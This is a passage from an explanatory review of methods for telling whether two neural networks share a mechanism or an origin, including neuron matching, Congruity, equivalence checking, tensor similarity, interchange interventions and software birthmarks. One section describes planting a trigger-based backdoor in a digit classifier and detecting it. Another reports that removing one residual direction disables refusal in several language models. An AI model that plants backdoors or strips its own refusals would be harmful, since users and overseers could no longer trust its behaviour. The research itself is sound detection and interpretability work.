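Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used a stronger baseline. They recorded neuron activations in five separately trained GPT-2 small models on five million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neurons in the other four that correlated best with it. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the activations in each layer of those four models. A rotated layer responds to the same text and carries the same information, but its individual units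 no longer correspond to neurons. If a neuron matches the real layer much better than the rotated one, shared inputs alone can't explain the match.

A neuron counted as universal if the real match's correlation was more than 0.5 higher than the rotated one's. Only 5.7% of neurons met this standard at the last checkpoint studied, three-quarters of the way through training. With a threshold of 0.4 the figure was 11.3%, and with 0.6 it was 2.4%. Most neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

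Disabling the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while disabling the others, about 94% of the total, reportedly changed them very little. This result is surprising, and the experiment would be worth repeating before anyone concludes that models share most of the neurons that matter. The small share of universal neurons doesn't show that the models use different mechanisms either, because one model may use a single neuron to represent what another spreads over several, as in the earlier example of the rotated axes.

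Feature dictionaries are meant to deal with this by matching recurring patterns instead of single neurons. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used the most common kind, sparse autoencoders, to compare two language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Mamba has no attention heads and passes information along the text in a running state. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features at every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature that correlated best with it across a million tokens.

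The best matches had an average correlation of 0.681. The team also ran three comparisons that make this number much easier to interpret:

- Pythia against a dictionary with random weights, which allows for the large number of candidates. The average would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time.
- Pythia against another Pythia model trained from a different seed, which gave 0.725.
- Two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model, which gave 0.806.

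Even a model compared with itself falls well short of 1, because retraining the dictionary produces somewhat different features. Changing the seed lowers the average by another 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.04 more. Most of the gap between the cross-architecture average of 0.681 and 1 therefore comes from the measuring tool, which is not clear from that figure alone.

Simple features matched best, and many of the near-perfect matches were between features that respond to a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Any two models that read the same text could have a feature for the word "in", so these matches are weak evidence of how the models solve a task. Features for more abstract themes matched less well, although this may be because two features with the same theme respond most strongly to different examples. Training dictionaries on untrained models would show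 how many of the simple matches come from the text alone.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also found a difference in mechanism that the correlations hadn't revealed. Both models can continue a repeated sequence: if B followed A earlier, they predict B the next time A appears. In a transformer, an attention head retrieves B from the position where it occurred. The team patched activations in Mamba and found that it combines A and B and stores the result one position later. The procedures are the same at a high level, but anyone looking for the information in the same place in both models would miss it.

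### Congruity

Sun and Toneva tried to compare mechanisms without first working out what they are. Their method, Congruity, compares families of networks rather than single ones. As Sun and Toneva explain in their slides, if two models use the same algorithm, suitable changes to one should make its activations look like the other's. The method works as follows:

1. Make two variants of model A and two of model B by changing components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the mechanism alone.
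2. Run all the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Check whether one A variant is closer to the other A variant than to a B variant, then do the same starting from B.
4. Repeat with new variants. Let p be the fraction of rounds in which the A variant was closer to its own family, and q the same fraction for B.

The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p + q - 1|$$

If activations can't distinguish the families, p and q are both about 0.5, and congruity is 1. If every variant is closer to its own family, p and q are both 1, and congruity is 0. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, congruity is 0.3.

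Sun and Toneva measure distance by finding the linear map that best turns one network's activations into the other's and recording the remaining error. They do this in both directions and take the larger error. The map can rotate or shrink the activations but can't stretch them.

They first tested Congruity on the 600 transformers they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Networks that used the same procedure had high congruity, even though they varied from two to six layers and from 32 to 2,048 numbers per token. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting and counting procedures. Most studies of activations lack a control for shared inputs and behaviour, but here neither can explain the pattern, because all 600 networks read the same kind of lists and gave nearly the same answers.

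They then applied the method to the John and Mary task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. For each model they made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with outputs from a sentence in which the names were swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This agrees with earlier studies, which Sun and Toneva interpret as finding different circuits in the two families. But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, and either difference could change the activations without changing the algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high congruity, and the team couldn't establish why. The hand-built networks are therefore better evidence for the method than the language models are.

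### What Congruity takes for granted

The method requires researchers to know which components are outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, since researchers need only identify parts that can change without affecting the behaviour. But backup heads can make an important component look unimportant, and altering that component could change the mechanism.

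A more serious difficulty is that the variants have to represent all the ways of implementing the same algorithm. In the test with 600 networks, the variants were trained separately and had different sizes and weights. For GPT-2 and Pythia, each family of variants came from a single trained model with some heads altered, which covers far fewer implementations.

The size of the alterations also affects the result. If the alterations barely change the activations, every variant will be closest to its own family, and even two seeds with the same algorithm could have a congruity of 0. If they change the activations greatly, variants of the same model may be as far apart as different models, which could make unrelated mechanisms look the same. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with alterations of different sizes, and include both models known to share an algorithm and models known to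 differ.

Congruity can also be high when the two families differ. Suppose A's variants are almost identical, while B's are scattered widely around them. Each A variant is closest to another A variant, so p is 1. If each B variant is closer to A's cluster than to any other B variant, q is 0. Congruity is then 1, the highest possible score, although the families are easy to tell apart. Reporting p and q separately would reveal the difference.

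A linear distance may also miss information that the networks store in a nonlinear form. Sun and Toneva accept this limitation and suggest other distances. They also prove bounds that relate the distance between activations to their definition of a shared explanation. The upper bound depends on how widely the implementations of each explanation vary, so two networks with identical activations could still have different explanations if those implementations vary enough.

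All these methods compare values without showing how the networks use them. Two networks may both contain the running sum 1, 3, 6, 10 even if only one uses it to produce the answer. Interchange interventions can test this by replacing the value and checking whether the answer changes as it should if the network uses that value.

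## Establishing equivalence by proof and by intervention

A proof that two programs are equivalent can cover every input, including those that tests leave out. For the summing loop and the formula n(n + 1)/2, the proof is short if we ignore the size limit on the computer's integers. Before the first pass, i is 0, and the loop's sum and i(i + 1)/2 are both 0. If the sum after i passes is i(i + 1)/2, the next pass adds i + 1 and makes it (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same expression with i + 1 in place of i, so the formula holds after every pass.

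Someone had to devise that proof, and no automatic procedure can replace that work in every case. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, applies to questions about the function a program computes, such as whether another program computes the same one. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no procedure can answer such a question correctly for all programs.

No tool can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then returns `total(n)`. The new program is equivalent to `total` if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. A tool that could always judge equivalence could therefore tell us whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

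A tool can still succeed on many pairs if it is allowed to give up on some, or if it limits its proofs to code that can't run forever.

### Proving that small blocks match

In *Semantics-Based Obfuscation-Resilient Binary Code Similarity Comparison*, Luo, Ming and colleagues (2017) present CoP, a plagiarism detector that combines small proofs with approximate matching. CoP divides compiled code into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. A block has no loops, so it always finishes. CoP runs each block on symbols instead of numbers to get a formula for every output.

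In one of their examples, the original block is on the left and the suspect is on the right:

```
p = a + b;        s = x + y;
q = a - b;        t = x - y;
```

CoP doesn't know in advance which inputs correspond, so it tries different pairings and uses a theorem prover to check which outputs match. If a equals x and b equals y, then p always equals s and q always equals t. If a equals y and b equals x, p still equals s, but q is y − x, which isn't t.

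Luo and colleagues also show how a plagiarist could disguise the block by adding temporary values and an output that the program doesn't need. A similar disguise would be:

```
d = y + 7;
e = x - 7;
s = d + e;
t = x - y;
w = 2 * x;
```

The sevens cancel, so s is still x + y. If k of the original block's n outputs have a match in the suspect, the score is k/n. Here the score is 2/2, or 1, and the suspect's extra outputs do not lower it. If the roles were reversed, only two of the five outputs would have a match, and the score would be 0.4.

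CoP counts two blocks as equivalent if their score is above a threshold, which Luo and colleagues set at 0.7. This is looser than a proof of equivalence, since a block with four outputs could pass with one of them unmatched.

CoP then compares paths, the sequences of blocks that a program can run through. Suppose the original's path is A, B, C, D, E and the suspect's is A, X, B, Y, D, Z, E. The longest common subsequence, the longest list of matching blocks that occur in the same order in both, is A, B, D, E. CoP divides the length of this subsequence by the length of the original path, which gives 4/5, so adding more useless blocks to the suspect wouldn't change the score.

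Splitting a block in two could defeat the method, because each half would contain only about half of the outputs. CoP therefore joins neighbouring blocks that have no match and compares them again.

Luo and colleagues tested CoP on a small web server, thttpd, using 13 kinds of obfuscation. The scores ranged from 86% to 100%, with the lowest for control-flow flattening, which sends the program through a central dispatcher after each block. Two other tools for comparing compiled code scored 5% and 3% on that obfuscation. CoP still scored 87% to 91% on combinations of two obfuscations, while independently written web servers scored below 2%.

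A test with MD5, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, is more informative about algorithms. OpenSSH uses the MD5 code from the OpenSSL library and scored 82% to 100% against that code, even when disguised. Two other packages, with independently written MD5 code, scored only 12% to 30%. All these programs must produce the same fingerprints, and the MD5 standard specifies the steps in detail, so a low score is weak evidence that two programs use different algorithms.

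Luo and colleagues detect an algorithm, rather than a copy of particular code, by comparing the suspect program with several reference implementations and taking the highest score. Interpretability researchers could do something similar with networks built to solve a task in known ways, such as the 600 that Sun and Toneva made.

CoP would probably not match the summing loop with the formula, because no block in the loop computes n(n + 1)/2. CoP proves properties of what each block does and then checks the order of the blocks, so its result depends on the steps as well as the final answer.

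### Exact checks on small networks

Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle for ordinary feed-forward networks, because they always finish after a fixed number of steps. A procedure can always decide whether two ReLU networks compute the same function, but it may take too long.

In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022), Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. They write both networks as conditions, give them the same input and add the condition that their outputs differ. If no input satisfies all the conditions, the networks are equivalent. If one does, the solver usually returns it as a counterexample.

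The ReLU layer from the section on normalisation shows how this works. The original and its rearranged copy are

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(-x), \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(-3x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(4x)$$

Each ReLU returns either its input or zero, so the solver can check each case separately. If x is zero or more, both functions equal 2x. If x is negative, both equal −3x. These cases cover every input, so the functions are equivalent.

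The number of cases can double with each added ReLU. Two networks with 50 hidden units each could have up to 2^100 cases, about 10^30. Solvers can skip many of these, but Eleftheriadis and colleagues report that the method doesn't scale even to the usual networks for recognising MNIST digits.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that equivalence can be tested quickly for networks with one hidden layer. For any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards, the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every pair. Transformers add a further difficulty because their attention heads use softmax, which involves exponentials, and most of the solvers used to prove equivalence can't handle those.

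People often need to know only that two networks are approximately equivalent, for example that their outputs differ by less than some tolerance or that they choose the same top answer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) shows that checking for the same top answer is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for checking that outputs stay within a tolerance. But it also presents a way to speed up verification when the two networks have similar weights.

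The tool VeryDiff tracks the difference between the networks at every layer. Suppose an input between 0 and 10 passes through a weight of 1 in one network and 0.98 in the other. The results lie between 0 and 10 and between 0 and 9.8, so judging from these ranges alone, they could differ by as much as 10. The actual difference is 0.02 times the input, which is never more than 0.2.

On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, the method's median speed-up over a leading general-purpose verifier was more than 300-fold. Each test compared a network with a pruned copy, which had some of its weights removed. The method should help less with networks trained from different seeds, whose weights may have little in common. Teuber and colleagues also found that tracking differences doesn't help prove that two networks always choose the same top answer.

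These checks establish what the networks compute, but not how they do it. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses a finite chain of logical rewrites to connect networks that compute the same function, for one class of networks with integer weights. But ordinary algebra connects the loop to the formula in much the same way, so such a chain isn't evidence of a shared mechanism.

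### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, reduce the cost by changing the design of the networks. They argue that a good similarity score should meet three criteria:

- It depends on the networks and not on a choice of test data.
- It ignores changes to the weights that leave the function alone.
- It is quick to compute, even for large networks.

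Centred kernel alignment (CKA) fails the first criterion, and directly comparing weights fails the second. The team thinks no score can meet all three for today's standard networks. The result on ReLU networks supports this. If a score were 1 exactly when two deep ReLU networks computed the same function, calculating it quickly would solve a coNP-complete problem and so prove that P equals NP, which most experts doubt.

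Their score, tensor similarity, works on networks that multiply values where ordinary networks use functions like ReLU. The basic component is a bilinear layer:

$$\mathrm{layer}(x) = D\big((Lx) \odot (Rx)\big)$$

L, R and D are tables of weights, and x is the list of inputs with a constant 1 added. The layer calculates Lx and Rx, multiplies them entry by entry (the ⊙ sign) and uses D to combine the products. Each output is therefore a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, such as 3x₁x₂ + x₁² + 2.

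This makes comparison much easier, because two polynomials that always agree must have the same coefficients. However, one network can store the coefficient of xy under "x times y", another under "y times x", and another partly under each. Averaging the two entries removes this difference.

If A and B are the two networks' full tables of coefficients, the score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A \,|\, M \,|\, B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert_M\,\lVert B\rVert_M}$$

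M does the averaging and sets how much each coefficient counts. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1, as in ordinary cosine similarity. The team chose M so that the numerator equals the average product of the two networks' outputs over inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution. They calculate this average from the weights, without running the networks.

For example, suppose one network returns xy and another returns xy + x². The average product of their outputs is 1. The average squares of their outputs are 1 and 4, so the score is 1/√(1 × 4), or 0.5.

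The score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. Networks that return xy and 5xy therefore have a score of 1. In a classifier, multiplying all the outputs by five wouldn't change the top answer but would make the network more confident.

This guarantee is weaker for networks with several layers. Their full table of coefficients is too large to store, so the team goes through the layers one at a time and averages only within each. If one network multiplies x by y and then squares the result, while another squares x and y and then multiplies them, both return x²y², but their score is 0. For deep networks, a score of 1 still shows that the functions are the same up to scale, but identical functions can also get a low score.

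### Finding a planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted one in a small network that reads digits from photos of house numbers. They added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and changed the labels of those images to 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%.

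The team compared versions of the network saved before and after the attack. They took the average similarity between two versions saved on the same side of the attack, and subtracted the average similarity between one version saved before it and one saved after. A larger difference means the change is easier to see.

| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
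| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. Tensor similarity needed no images and pointed to the affected digit. However, the test requires versions of the network from before the attack, so an auditor who received only the finished network would have nothing to compare it with.

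The larger limitation is that the method excludes nearly all models in use today, including GPT-2 and Pythia. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multiplication-based transformers can perform about as well as standard ones, but their largest example is a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters.

### Does the same function mean the same internal logic?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that their score verifies whether two sub-networks "execute identical internal logic". For a network taken as a whole, the guarantee doesn't support this. A bilinear layer can compute xy with a single hidden unit that multiplies x by y. It can also use two units and the identity

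$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

For 3 and 5, the layer with one unit computes 15 directly. The layer with two units computes (3 + 5)² = 64 and (3 − 5)² = 4, divides each by 4, and subtracts 1 from 16 to get 15. People once multiplied large numbers the second way, using printed tables of squares. Most of them would probably have called it a different method from long multiplication, but the two layers have a tensor similarity of exactly 1.

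The team's second criterion requires this, since they say that spreading a mechanism over several neurons should not affect the score. As a result, tensor similarity is a good test of the compared piece's function but a poor test of the steps inside it.

The score can still provide evidence about mechanism if a researcher divides both networks into corresponding parts and compares each pair. If every pair has a score of 1 and the parts connect in the same way, the networks carry out the same steps at that level of detail. CoP similarly gets evidence about steps by comparing blocks before it compares paths.

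The researcher would also have to check the scale of each part. If a network adds the outputs of two parts, making one of them five times larger changes the sum, even though that part still scores 1 when compared with its original version. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing individual paths through a deep network as a next step.

### Testing whether a network uses a value

The best evidence about a standard network's steps usually comes from experiments on its internals. He and colleagues built two networks of four noisy units each. In one network, every unit reads the other three, while in the other the units form a chain and each copies the one before. Two time steps after the experimenter sets the input, the output matches it 57.8% of the time in both networks, regardless of the other units' starting values. Input-output tests at that delay therefore can't distinguish the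 networks, however many are run, but recording one unit in the middle would give odds of about 20 to 1 after 17 trials.

Recording shows that a value is present. An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses it. The experimenter needs an explanation that names an intermediate value and predicts what will happen if that value changes. Suppose the explanation is that a network adds a list of numbers one at a time and keeps the running sum in a particular group of units. The test would go like this:

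1. Run the network on the base list 1, 2, 3, 4 and pause after the 2, when the running sum should be 3.
2. Run it on a donor list that starts 5, 1 and save the group's activations after the 1, when the running sum should be 6.
3. Copy the saved activations into the base run and let it continue with 3 and 4.

If the explanation is right, the network will answer 13 instead of 10. If the network doesn't use those units, the answer will stay at 10.

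Researchers can apply this test to two networks even if their layers and heads don't correspond, because the prediction is about each network's answer, but they still have to find the right group of units in each. He et al. cite a warning by Sutter et al. that tests of this kind can be too permissive. The more freedom researchers have in choosing which pattern of activations to swap, the easier it is to find one that passes the test.

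He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to compute whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones so far. Each network reads the string one digit at a time and updates its hidden units after each digit. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The team paused each network after three digits, replaced the values of some of its six hidden units with those from a run on a donor string, and then fed it three more digits. With the base 100, the donor 110 and the ending 010, the network should output "even" without the swap, because 100010 has two ones. After a successful swap, it should output "odd", because 110010 has three.

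Swapping units that carry no information would appear to succeed about half the time, because half of the donor strings give the same answer as the base. The team therefore required a success rate above 90%. The smallest set that met this standard had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

The test doesn't identify the whole procedure. A network that counted the ones and then checked whether the count was odd would pass, as would one that only kept track of odd or even. Swapping all six units would succeed in any accurate network, because the network would then continue from the donor string. To tell two procedures apart, the experimenter has to find an intervention under which they would give different answers.

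### The cost of being sure

A researcher can't try every possible sentence on a language model, so a claim such as "two heads are enough" has to be based on a sample. The usual approach is to try many sets of heads on the same prompts and report the best one. This favours sets that happened to do well on those prompts. With 100 prompts, He and colleagues found that this approach accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time.

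They propose a stricter test, called a certificate, which works like a series of bets against the claim being false. The researcher starts with one unit of money and bets on the result of each intervention, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to the researcher if the claim were false. If the claim is false, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A researcher who reaches 20 can therefore stop and accept the claim with a 5% risk of error, even without having decided in advance how many trials to run.

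Let α be the accepted risk of error. Any certificate that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. D* measures how much information each trial gives, under the best choice of trials, for telling the real network apart from the most similar one for which the claim is false. For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 trials. If D* is zero, as when someone tests the two four-unit networks only by their outputs, no number of trials is enough.

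For a claim that some set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, D* is about 0.01 if the best set's true rate is 94%. Closer to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. He and colleagues measured this on several versions of one recurrent network:

| Best set's margin over the 90% threshold | Minimum average trials | Median trials used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
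| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

The tests used more trials than the minimum partly because they also had to find out which of 42 candidate sets worked.

The five GPT-2 models that differ only in seed show the same effect. Certifying that two heads are enough at the 90% threshold took a median of 391 interventions for the model whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and about 73,000 for the one whose best pair succeeds 90.5%.

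He and colleagues then audited seven newer language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before starting, they wrote down each claim and how many interventions they expected it to need. Of the 223 claims they audited, 220 received a certificate, after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of these.

With a 5% risk of error for each claim, as many as 11 of the 220 could have been wrong, but in a separate check on new prompts, every certified set was above its threshold. The three claims that failed all involved the smallest model and a 98% threshold. The sets tested most had success rates of 98.0% to 98.1%, and 200,000 interventions were not enough to show whether they were above the threshold.

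Showing that two networks need different numbers of heads usually takes more computation. The researcher has to find one set that works in one network, but rule out every set of that size in the other. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. The team determined the exact number of heads in 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capital cities, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three.

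The method also works for claims about safety. Using only 120 to 200 interventions per model, He and colleagues certified in five of the models that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of these requests before the removal and at most 1.4% afterwards. Refusal therefore depends on one direction in all five. This is a real similarity, but the models may still recognise harmful requests in different ways.

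### Whether a different circuit size is a different mechanism

Networks with different circuit sizes have different circuits under He and colleagues' definition, but it is less clear that they have different mechanisms. All 30 recurrent networks track whether the number of ones so far is odd, and they all use that information in the same way. Some keep it in two units and others in three or four, a difference that should not matter under the second criterion of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues.

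The count also depends on treating single units as the natural pieces, which the earlier example of the rotated axes showed to be risky.

Some differences in size come mostly from the choice of threshold. In the five GPT-2 seed models, the best pairs of heads succeed 90.5%, 90.7%, 95.6%, 96.3% and 97.5% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, the first two models need three heads and the others need two. At 90% all five need two, and at 98% all five need three. The success rates fall into two groups about five points apart, but the sizes reflect this only at some thresholds. Reporting the best success rate for each number of heads would be more informative than a single size.

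The difference between these five models and OpenAI's GPT-2 small is much larger. GPT-2 small's best pair succeeds 46.6% of the time, so a small change in the threshold would not remove the difference. An auditor who planned to monitor two heads would need to know about it, whether or not it counts as a different mechanism.

The positions of the heads suggest that the models may differ in more than the number of heads. The three heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8, and all help keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. In each seed model, one head of the pair is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10, where GPT-2 small has its name movers. If the later head copies names, the seed models produce the answer partly by a different mechanism. If it only blocks attention to the repeated name, they use the same mechanism as GPT-2 small with fewer heads.

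## Telling a copy from an independent solution

The five GPT-2 seed models learned to pick the right name in separate training runs, so if two of them share a mechanism, each learned it independently. A fine-tuned model can share its base model's mechanism simply because it started as a copy. A similarity score may be high in both cases, so before using one, a researcher has to decide whether to ask where two networks came from or how they work.

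Software engineers usually ask whether one program was copied from another when they suspect theft. Two companies can generally sell programs that do the same job, as long as neither copied the other's code. A useful test therefore has to detect disguised copies without flagging independently written programs.

### Birthmarks

A birthmark is a property extracted from a program as evidence of its origin, such as the runtime values that Jhi and colleagues compared. *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks* (Myles and Collberg, 2004) mentions an early court case in which IBM showed that someone had copied the built-in software of its PC-AT computer. IBM's evidence was the order in which the code saved and restored the processor's registers. Programmers can often choose this order freely, so two people working separately would be unlikely to make the same choices throughout.

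Myles and Collberg set two requirements. Let f(p) be the birthmark of program p:

- Resilience: if someone disguises p as p′ without changing what it does, then f(p′) = f(p).
- Credibility: if someone independently writes a program q for the same task, then f(q) ≠ f(p).

A birthmark can easily meet either requirement alone. One made of a program's outputs would survive any disguise that preserves behaviour, but it would also match every correct competing program. One made of the program's exact text would rarely match a competing program, but renaming one variable would change it.

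Copying is especially hard to detect in small programs because they leave the programmer few choices. Tamada, Okamoto and colleagues, in *Dynamic Software Birthmarks to Detect the Theft of Windows Applications*, warn that two tiny programs may have the same birthmark even if different people wrote them. Myles and Collberg compared recursive and iterative versions of programs that compute factorials and Fibonacci numbers. Their own birthmark, based on repeated patterns in the path a program takes as it runs, scored the factorial programs as 50% similar and the Fibonacci programs as 7%. Four older birthmarks gave 100% in seven of eight comparisons. A circuit of two or three attention heads may also leave little room for differences that would help tell a copy from an independent solution.

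### Six programs that read the same images

Schuler, Dallmeier and Lindig, in *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java*, based their birthmark on how a program uses Java's standard library. The library supplies common objects such as lists and stacks, and the tool records the calls that each object receives. It then cuts each record into short overlapping runs, which were five calls long in the main tests. If a stack receives the calls pop, empty, peek and peek, the runs of length two are pop–empty, empty–peek and peek–peek. The birthmark is the set of all these runs.

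The score for two programs is the Jaccard overlap of their sets. Schuler and colleagues treated 0.8 or more as a copy, 0.2 or less as independent work, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Saarland University's project page describes a test of six programs that read PNG images, run on about 100 files. Of the 15 pairs of different programs, 12 had similarity scores of 0.03 or less, two scored 0.08 and 0.09, and JIMI and JIU scored highest at 0.25. Each program scored 0.99 or 1.00 against a second run of itself, and at least 0.99 against versions of itself disguised by two obfuscation tools.

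Six XML parsers gave similar results, except that Aelfred and XP scored 0.24, mainly because the test setup made every parser call the same standard handler, which requires calls in a certain order. When the team ignored those calls, the score fell to 0.00. Networks trained on the same data with the same architecture share far more of their setup than these parsers did, so a network birthmark has to allow for the similarity that a shared setup produces.

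Schuler and colleagues also tested Myles and Collberg's birthmark on one of the PNG readers. It gave a similarity of only 0.08 between the original and a disguised copy, although in Myles and Collberg's own evaluation it had scored 100% on all 34 disguised versions of a small program. Resilience on one program is therefore weak evidence of resilience on another.

### How differently people solve the same problem

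A birthmark is credible only if independent solutions differ in detail. In *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010) measured this difference. They asked about 400 computer science students, many working in small teams, to write a Java function that takes a string of email addresses and separates the valid ones from the invalid. Tutors supervised the work to prevent copying. The students handed in 156 programs, of which 109 compiled and passed every test.

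The researchers then ran two clone detectors with settings loose enough to produce many false matches in normal use. A full match had to cover at least 90% of the statements in both programs, while any shared clone counted as a partial match.

| Detector | Programs compared | Pairs with a partial match | Pairs with a full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConQAT, which compares tokens | 109 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
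| DECKARD, which compares syntax trees | 50 | 9.7% | 0.8% |

Better detectors might not help much. Juergens and colleagues inspected 55 pairs by hand and found only four in which both students had used the same data structures and algorithms throughout. Students differed even in how they split the string. Some called a library function that splits text at a pattern, some used a different library tool, and others wrote their own loops.

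This result is poor for an engineer who wants to find every function that does the same job, but reassuring for someone investigating plagiarism, because a full match between two independent solutions to this exercise would be very unusual. The study used only one small specification in one language, a limitation that *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?* also points out.

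The count of four depends on the level of description. Nearly all the students presumably split the string, checked each address and put it in one of two collections. Described that way, most of the 109 programs use the same algorithm. The name circuit is usually described at about that level too.

### When the two questions have opposite answers

Origin and mechanism can vary independently, which gives four cases for networks:

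| Pair of networks | Common origin? | Shared mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| A network and a copy with its units reordered | Yes | Yes |
| Two seeds that learned the same algorithm | No | Yes |
| A base model and a fine-tune that solves the task in a new way | Yes | No |
| Two seeds that learned different algorithms | No | No |

A good birthmark, meaning a property used to detect copying, must not match two networks that learned the same algorithm from different random seeds, but a good test of mechanism must count them as the same. When a network is fine-tuned from another and learns a new method, the birthmark must still match the original, while the test of mechanism must count the two as different.

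For a software birthmark, which is used to detect copying, Myles and Collberg advise extracting details that are likely to differ between independent programs. Those are often details that a test of mechanism should ignore, such as the order of a layer's hidden units. Making a measure more sensitive to them therefore improves it as a birthmark but makes it worse as a test of mechanism.

The same problem affects how researchers check their measures. Suppose a new score is high between models and their fine-tunes and low between unrelated models. This is good evidence that the score detects common origin, but little evidence that it detects shared mechanisms, because the check included no unrelated models known to share a mechanism.

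### Testing for a common starting point

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ask whether two models began from separate random weights. They count models that did as independent, even if both learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

Their exact test relies on the fact that fine-tuning normally leaves hidden units in their original order, whereas separately trained networks have no reason to put similar units in the same places. The test works as follows:

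1. Pair the units in one layer of model A with those in the same layer of model B, by the similarity of their weights or activations.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.
3. Calculate how often a random pairing would follow it at least as closely. This is the p-value.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

For the second step they use Spearman's rank correlation:

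$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's position in A and its partner's position in B. Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 in A pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in B. The squared differences add up to 2, so r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible pairings score at least that high, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-values can be far smaller.

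Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 pairs that share an origin, with p-values too small to represent as ordinary floating-point numbers. It worked even on Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than two independently trained models' predictions differed from each other. Similar behaviour is therefore poor evidence that two models share an origin.

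The exact test assumes that both models have the same architecture and that their units are in the same order. A second test makes neither assumption. In many recent models, each MLP unit computes two values and multiplies them. The second test pairs units across the two models by the first value, pairs them again by the second, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If unit 7 in one model comes from unit 3 in the other, both pairings should match those two units.

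This test gives no exact p-values, but its results on 141 independent pairs were spread almost as evenly as p-values would be. The result was close to zero for every pair with a common origin. The test also detected the common origin despite several attempts to hide it, including retraining individual layers from scratch.

That last result complicates the distinction between origin and mechanism. The retrained layers started from new random weights and learned to reproduce the original layers' outputs, yet their units still matched the originals. So the second test's result seems to depend partly on what a layer has learned. In principle, two networks trained from different seeds might also look related if they developed nearly identical units.

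Zhu and colleagues checked for such false alarms by training two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same data from different random seeds. The second test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at four points in training. The downward trend may be chance, since there are only four results from one pair of models, and even 0.03 is far from the values for related models. But training stopped at 18 billion tokens, which is early for a model of this size, and nobody measured whether the two models shared any mechanisms. The experiment therefore shows that the test can recognize two similar models as independently trained, but not that it could still do so if they had learned the same circuit.

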